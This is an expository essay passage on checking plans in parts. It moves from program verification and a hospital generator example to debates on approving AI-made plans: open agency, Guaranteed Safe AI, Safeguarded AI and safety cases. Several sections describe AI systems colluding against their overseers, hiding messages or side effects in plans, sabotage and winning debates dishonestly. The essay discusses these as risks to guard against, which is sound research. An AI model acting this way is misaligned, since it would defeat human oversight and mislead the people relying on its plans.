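For programs, we can tell what is shared because the definition of the programming language covers every way a command can touch memory. If c accesses a cell that p does not account for, the logic treats this as a fault and {p} c {q} is false, so nobody can prove a specification that leaves out part of the footprint. Hospitals have no such definition, so a supplier can describe a scanner without mentioning fuel and the description will not look incomplete.

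### The Owicki-Gries test

Keeping everything separate is often impossible, because people and programs have to share things to work together. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, showed how to check programs that run at the same time and change the same variables. They call each running program a process, and their method has two stages:

1. Prove each process correct as if it ran alone, and write down the condition that must hold before each of its steps.
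2. Show that no step of any other process can make one of these conditions, or the process's final condition, false.

If both stages succeed, the processes can run together at any speed, and all their final conditions will hold.

For example, suppose x starts at 0, one process adds 1 and the other adds 2. In a simple proof for the process that adds 1, x is 0 before its step and 1 after it. This fails the test, since the other process may already have changed x to 2. A proof with looser conditions passes, with x at 0 or 2 before the step and 1 or 3 after it. For the process that adds 2, x is 0 or 1 before and 2 or 3 after. Neither process can now make the other's conditions false. When both have finished, x is 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it must be 3. This assumes that nothing can interrupt an addition. If a process could read x, wait, and then write its answer, it might overwrite the other's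 addition. The hospital teams similarly left a long gap between reading the meter and connecting.

The test catches the hospital's overload, although it compares only two teams at a time. Each team needs at least 200 kW spare before it connects. The test checks whether one team's connection could leave less than that for another, starting from any state in which both are allowed to connect. This can happen when 300 kW is spare, because one connection leaves only 100 kW. The generator is in that state when the third team has already connected, so the test takes account of the third team without mentioning it. Trying out two teams on an otherwise idle generator would not have revealed the problem.

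If each team has a limit of 160 kW, the hospital passes. Each team needs to know only that neither of the others draws more than 160 kW, since that leaves it at least 180 kW. No team can break this condition by connecting equipment within its own limit.

Checking for interference between processes adds many more checks. Ten processes of 20 steps each need 200 local checks, one per step. Each step also has to preserve the conditions before the 180 steps in the other nine processes, which requires as many as 36,000 interference checks, or 37,800 with the final conditions. If every process doubles in length, the local checks double and the interference checks quadruple. A proof with 200 lemmas needs only 200 local checks and a search for circular citations.

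Most interference checks are trivial, since a step can't make a condition false if it changes nothing the condition mentions. In one of Owicki and Gries's examples, two processes search a list for its first positive number, one checking the even positions and the other the odd ones. Only one part of one process's conditions mentions anything the other process changes, and that part takes a single line to check. The test also takes far less work than going through every possible order of events. Two processes of 20 steps can interleave in about 138 billion ways, but the test needs only about 800 checks.

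The method still depends on someone understanding the whole system. In a comment on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that the Owicki-Gries method is just one way of organizing the proof of a global invariant, a fact about the entire system that every step preserves. In the hospital, the invariant is that the three loads never total more than 500 kW.

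A missing interference check contributed to a major internet outage on October 19, 2025, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used a program called the Planner to draw up plans for which machines should answer requests to DynamoDB, its database service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. The failure went like this:

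1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its old check, overwrote the newer plan with its own.
4. The other Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than the one it had applied, including the one now in force.

DynamoDB's address in northern Virginia then pointed to no server, and operators had to repair it by hand. The delayed Enactor relied on its plan being newer than the one in force, but an update by any other Enactor could make that false. The Owicki-Gries test examines pairs of this kind, in which one process relies on a condition and another process takes a step that might falsify it.

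### Assume-guarantee contracts

When separate companies build the parts of a car or an aircraft, nobody may be able to inspect every step inside every part. Engineers can instead give each part a contract, with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example for an AI agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that another service supplies valid information about how much the agent may refund, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within that amount.

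A part satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds whenever its assumption does. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proved in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* that if every part satisfies its own contract, the parts together satisfy a combined one. The combined contract includes all the guarantees. Its assumption is weaker than the separate assumptions put together, because the parts' guarantees to one another already satisfy some of them.

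For the hospital, each team's original contract would guarantee a draw of at most 200 kW, assuming that the other two teams together draw at most 300 kW. But those two teams guarantee only that their combined draw will stay within 400 kW. An engineer comparing the contracts would see the mismatch before anything was connected. With limits of 160 kW, each team can assume that the other two together draw at most 340 kW, which holds because they guarantee at most 320 kW.

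Contracts have a loophole when the guarantees depend on each other. Suppose each team promises to stay within 160 kW as long as the other two stay within 320 kW between them. If all three then draw 200 kW, each team's promise no longer applies, because the other two are drawing 400 kW, so nobody has broken a contract. The same circularity occurs in a proof when two lemmas cite each other. To close the loophole, the engineer has to ask for limits that each team will keep whatever the others do.

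Some requirements concern the order of steps rather than any single step. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking the plans of AI agents, attaches a condition and a guarantee to every tool that an agent can use. It also has rules about the whole sequence. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up that reservation, so nobody could confirm that the agent followed the rule by examining the cancellation alone.

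### Other ways in which plans differ from proofs

A theorem has a fixed statement, such as the two lines of Lean that express the Riemann hypothesis, but people who ask for a plan may leave out what they care about most. In an example from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the patients, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A robot that finds a patient looking ill during a rest period could leave and still obey this instruction. Writing the goal in a formal language does not solve the problem, because the translation can introduce its own errors, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns.

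A lemma is either true or false, so any doubt about it is doubt about the checking, which more checking can remove. A step in a plan may fail even if everyone has read the plan correctly. If a plan has 20 necessary steps and each has a 99% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about an 82% chance. The calculation uses each step's chance given the earlier steps, which may differ from its usual chance. A fuel truck may reach the hospital on 99% of ordinary days, but the storm that cuts off the power may also block the road.

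A proof does not become less correct during a long review, such as the one Hales and Ferguson's proof went through. An approval for the hospital's generator could be out of date within months if another department plugs in heaters for the winter. A slow review can therefore make a plan less safe, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

A theorem is often true even when its proof is flawed, as with the gap in the Kepler proof. Carrying out a flawed plan has effects that correcting the plan doesn't undo. AWS had restored DynamoDB's address records by 2:25 a.m., but customers could not launch new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. During the outage, the system that manages the physical machines had lost its connections to many of them. When it tried to renew them all, the attempts timed out, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. Zhu and Wang consider compensation a weaker protection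 than prevention for irreversible actions, which include some payments, messages and physical actions.

### What plans have in their favor

The hospital can connect its new equipment in stages. Suppose the engineer connects the scanner suite, runs the generator for a night and reads the meter, then does the same with the laboratory. The meter now shows 100 kW to spare, which is too little for the cooling system, so that has to wait. This catches the problem even if nobody had thought about the three loads together. If the engineer also reads the fuel gauge after each stage, they may notice the fuel shortage too.

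Mathematicians can test a conjecture on examples, but examples alone can't prove a theorem about infinitely many cases. A plan only has to work in the circumstances where people carry it out, so a trial in the same hospital with the same generator is strong evidence that it will succeed.

Trials can miss problems, especially interference. A trial with one team's equipment doesn't show what happens when all three teams' equipment runs together, and the hospital might get through several power cuts before the three loads coincide. Owicki and Gries warned in 1976 that testing rarely uncovers all the mistakes in programs that run in parallel, because the interaction that causes an error may not occur during the test. Carrying out a plan in stages helps only if a problem shows up before the next stage begins and while the last one can still be reversed.

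People can also limit the damage from a mistake without knowing in advance what the mistake will be. During the AWS outage, faulty health checks caused the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, to take working equipment out of service. AWS then planned a cap on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when such checks fail, which would help whatever made the checks faulty. AWS also decided to build tests for the recovery procedure that had failed.

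Plans can also have margins. With limits of 160 kW, the hospital has 20 kW in reserve. If the engineer lowered the limits to 125 kW, any one team could draw twice its share by mistake and the total would still be only 500 kW. A margin makes a plan stable, much as an argument is stable when it rests on 60 favorable drug studies and needs only 46.

Margins leave resources unused, which in the hospital's case would be 125 kW. Khan's default method for keeping AI agents within a spending cap reserved four to six times what they spent. A more exact estimate brought the reserve down to roughly the true cost, but added one or two seconds to each request. A margin also protects only the quantity that somebody thought to measure. With limits of 125 kW, the hospital's fuel would last about 27 hours, still short of the 30 it needs.

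## Arguments over checking AI-made plans in parts

The hospital's engineer could understand every part of the generator plan. An AI system might one day propose a plan that no engineer could have written, such as a new design for a country's power grid. Researchers disagree about whether people could safely approve such a plan by dividing up the judging. Most of the argument has taken place in essays and online posts.

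### Separate planners, critics and workers

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes dividing the work by job. He contrasts a single AI agent, which plans in private and carries out its own plans, with what he calls an open agency:

1. Several AI models propose plans for a goal that people have set.
2. Other systems compare and criticize the plans, which helps people choose one.
3. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules.
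4. Independent monitors follow the results, so that people can revise the plan.

The agency discards most of the proposals. Planners have to write down their plans because other systems must act on them, and Drexler thinks a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He allows for very capable models in any of the roles. He expects separating the roles to make failures less catastrophic, because a bad planner cannot act and a bad worker controls only a small step. This approach fits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from auditing. It doesn't explain how critics should divide up a plan too long for any one of them to judge.

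Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that very capable systems could cooperate with each other against the people using them. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, he imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking a design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design, and the checker approves it if it can confirm that the commitment is real.

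The usual answer is that collusion is fragile because a single critic can expose it. If ten critics each had an 80% chance of colluding, independently of one another, all ten would collude only about 11% of the time. If the critics are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance that all ten collude is 80%. Drexler's argument therefore needs critics that really differ. The copies of Claude that reviewed each other's work in the Fermat project caught some mistakes, but nobody had given them a reason to collude.

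### Whether judging is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, thinks people can delegate a lot of work because judging it usually takes less skill than doing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* applies the same principle to research on making AI systems safe.

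Christiano also expects AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. In an older model of his, called HCH, a person does a little work on a question and delegates smaller questions to AI systems, which do the same until every remaining question is tiny.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this repeats the difficulty of delegation at every level. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator, chair or keyboard, he would expect to find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

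One of Wentworth's examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the house, which pulls warm air in from outside. The buyer feels a cold breeze and is satisfied. He expects safety research by AI systems to fall short in the same way, because the people commissioning it don't know what to look for.

A commenter on his post replied that a buyer only needs a product worth having, and that popular products often contain clever ideas that buyers never have time to discover. This is a good answer for refrigerators, but a weaker one for a plan that people cannot reverse, because one unnoticed fault could outweigh all the plan's benefits.

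In another of Wentworth's examples, a product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. Even after it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether that connector was to blame. This is much like the false argument with one wrong step in 100. Investigators can sometimes find the cause. The Ariane inquiry used data the rocket had sent back to trace its loss to one number. Drexler's monitors could keep similar records, though these would help only after a failure.

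Computer science has a simple case in which judging is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Optimists reply that a customer doesn't have to judge every program and can reject any that is hard to follow.

A proof assistant applies this rule strictly and rejects any argument with a missing step, even one that every expert finds convincing. The rule works for people only if they notice that they haven't understood something. Terence Tao's team did not send back the inequality with whole-number division because it looked fine.

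The proofs support Christiano's principle only where the author has put the work into a form that is easy to check. Hales and Ferguson's calculations took four years, and the referees then spent about four years on the proof but could not certify it. Nanoda checked the exported Riemann proof in 28 minutes.

### Plans whose effects nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky's main argument is about plans powerful enough to end the danger from unsafe AI, which he calls pivotal acts. He argues that if people can't already carry out such a plan, it must depend on facts about the world that the AI system knows and they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out what the plan will do. If they could foresee all the plan's effects, he says, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field.

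He compares the situation to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study it and still not understand why the air comes out cold. Checking the design in parts would not help them. It relies on fluids absorbing heat when they evaporate, and a blacksmith could approve every pipe and joint without learning this.

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also rejects the idea that safety must depend on one decisive act. AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by improving safety research and by demonstrating the risks convincingly, so less would depend on any single plan. But he agrees that people will have to rely more than usual on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions, because experience won't force them to correct their mistakes in time.

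The people in the thirteenth century could also switch the machine on and learn that it cools the room, but they might not learn what else it does. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they were safer in a house than the poisonous gases in earlier refrigerators. Chemists did not realize until the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which a trial in one house could not have revealed.

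### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to give plans something like a proof assistant's kernel. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

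For the hospital, the world model would describe the generator, the equipment and the fuel. The specification might be that the load never exceeds 500 kW and the fuel always lasts 30 hours. The verifier would have to show that the plan meets both conditions in every situation the model allows. A program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof, so people would not have to understand the AI system or the proof, but they would still have to trust the model and the specification.

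Dalrymple and colleagues expect to make the proof manageable by splitting the claim about the whole system into claims about its components, joined by contracts. Some components have no exact specification. For example, nobody can define precisely when a self-driving car has recognized an object correctly. But engineers can define a collision, so the requirement can apply to the whole car, and researchers are developing software to work out suitable contracts for the parts.

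They also show how errors in the model accumulate. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. More readers can reduce the errors in a long proof, but checking this proof again would not improve these figures. That would require a better model or a shorter plan. One suggestion is to approve a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

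Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not cover the threats that matter most. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers formally verified that certain flaws in the lander's software could not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

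Biology is harder. Dickson says that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise called the biological modeling "wildly past the state of the art". Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door.

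Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. She says that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as the 160 kW limits rejected some equipment that would have fitted. For Dickson's machine on the table, she suggests cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, although buyers would still need hardware that nobody had tampered with.

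She also proposes monitors that compare the world with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. A skeptic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless if people really had a guarantee. That objection is unfair because the guarantee covers only the model, and the monitor tests whether the model still applies. But the backup must also be safe in the new conditions, unlike the one on Ariane 5.

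An AI system could put a hidden message or a side effect into even a correct plan. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system can then only give that solution or refuse, so it has almost no room to add anything. But most practical problems have many acceptable solutions. For example, three teams can connect their equipment in six different orders, and the system's choice of order could carry information. In such cases, she suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

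Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter on her post asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Given the limits she describes, the method probably can't do this.

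### What each side can take from the long proofs

The optimists' best precedent is the Riemann proof, which mathematicians accepted after a machine checked it, though nobody had read it in full. People can therefore sometimes verify work far beyond their own abilities. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about effects in the world, and a theorem has no effects that a checker must foresee. The precedent supports Dalrymple and colleagues more than Drexler or Christiano, because only their proposal depends on an exact checker. The critics in Drexler's proposal would have to use judgment, as did the AI reviewers of the algebra paper, who missed gaps that formalization later exposed.

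The doubters' best precedent is that no machine can confirm that a specification is right. Lean accepted an AI agent's theorem that assumed its own conclusions, and some of the statements that Browning's team had reviewed by hand still contained errors. Both cases were in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what the words mean. Wentworth says he could not even write down what makes a refrigerator the best one for him. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

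The optimists have a partial answer, because some specifications are short. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines, and so could the hospital's limits on load and fuel. Any expert could confirm that those two limits are correct, but it would be much harder to confirm that the hospital needs no others.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build what Dalrymple and colleagues described is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, led it at first. In a note he added in 2024 to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he said he still considered the programme a form of open agency. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

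In late 2025, ARIA canceled Technical Area 2, which was to support a general-purpose Safeguarded AI system, and expanded Technical Area 1, which develops the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the cancellation "as part of a strategic pivot". Ammann has since become Programme Director. The first uses will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and the agency now reviews funding applications in quarterly batches.

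In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he chose these fields partly for speed, because he now expected AI to change society sooner than he had before and information technology gives faster feedback. He also pointed to a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. AI might now make the process faster and cheaper.

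The programme's new direction is close to what Dickson said people could reasonably hope for: better verification of code. This doesn't clearly vindicate him, since Ammann had already listed verified software and hardware among the most important uses. But the programme has moved toward fields whose parts already have exact descriptions, and it has not yet shown that anyone can write an adequate model of a less orderly field.

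### Safety cases

Engineers can argue that a system is safe without a complete proof by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites and uses them for military aircraft and air traffic control. By contrast, regulators approve airliners mainly by checking them against detailed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI systems to provide safety cases with numerical guarantees.

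Engineers usually start a safety case with one claim, such as that a reactor is acceptably safe, and divide it into claims about separate hazards. They keep dividing until each claim rests on a test, a calculation or an inspection. In a common notation for drawing these arguments, they can also state their assumptions and explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. That explanation is the composition rule, and it is often a matter of judgment. For example, an engineer may argue that a reactor is safe because two pumps are very unlikely to fail together. This argument holds only if the pumps fail independently, which Ariane 5's two reference units did not.

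Reviewers rarely check everything. Britain's nuclear inspectors examine a sample, focusing on the parts that matter most for safety, and question the operator about them. Many journal referees read proofs in much the same way.

The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had built up through separate design changes. Engineers had fitted the pipe around 1969, added a cooling system around 1979 that kept the pipe hot for much of the flight, and introduced midair refueling in the 1980s.

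The aircraft's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it only a few years before the accident, with the Ministry of Defence overseeing the work and the company QinetiQ advising. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. That record was a poor substitute for examining the pipe, but the work came down to documenting what people already believed.

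AI developers have begun to use similar arguments. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has required a governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. In September 2025 the company extended the requirement to some large-scale internal uses. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

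Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues sketched a safety case in 2025 for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has learned honesty through debate. They divided the argument into four claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while people are using it.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

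Experiments could provide fairly direct evidence for the first claim. The second is much harder to establish, because a dishonest system might win debates with obfuscated arguments.
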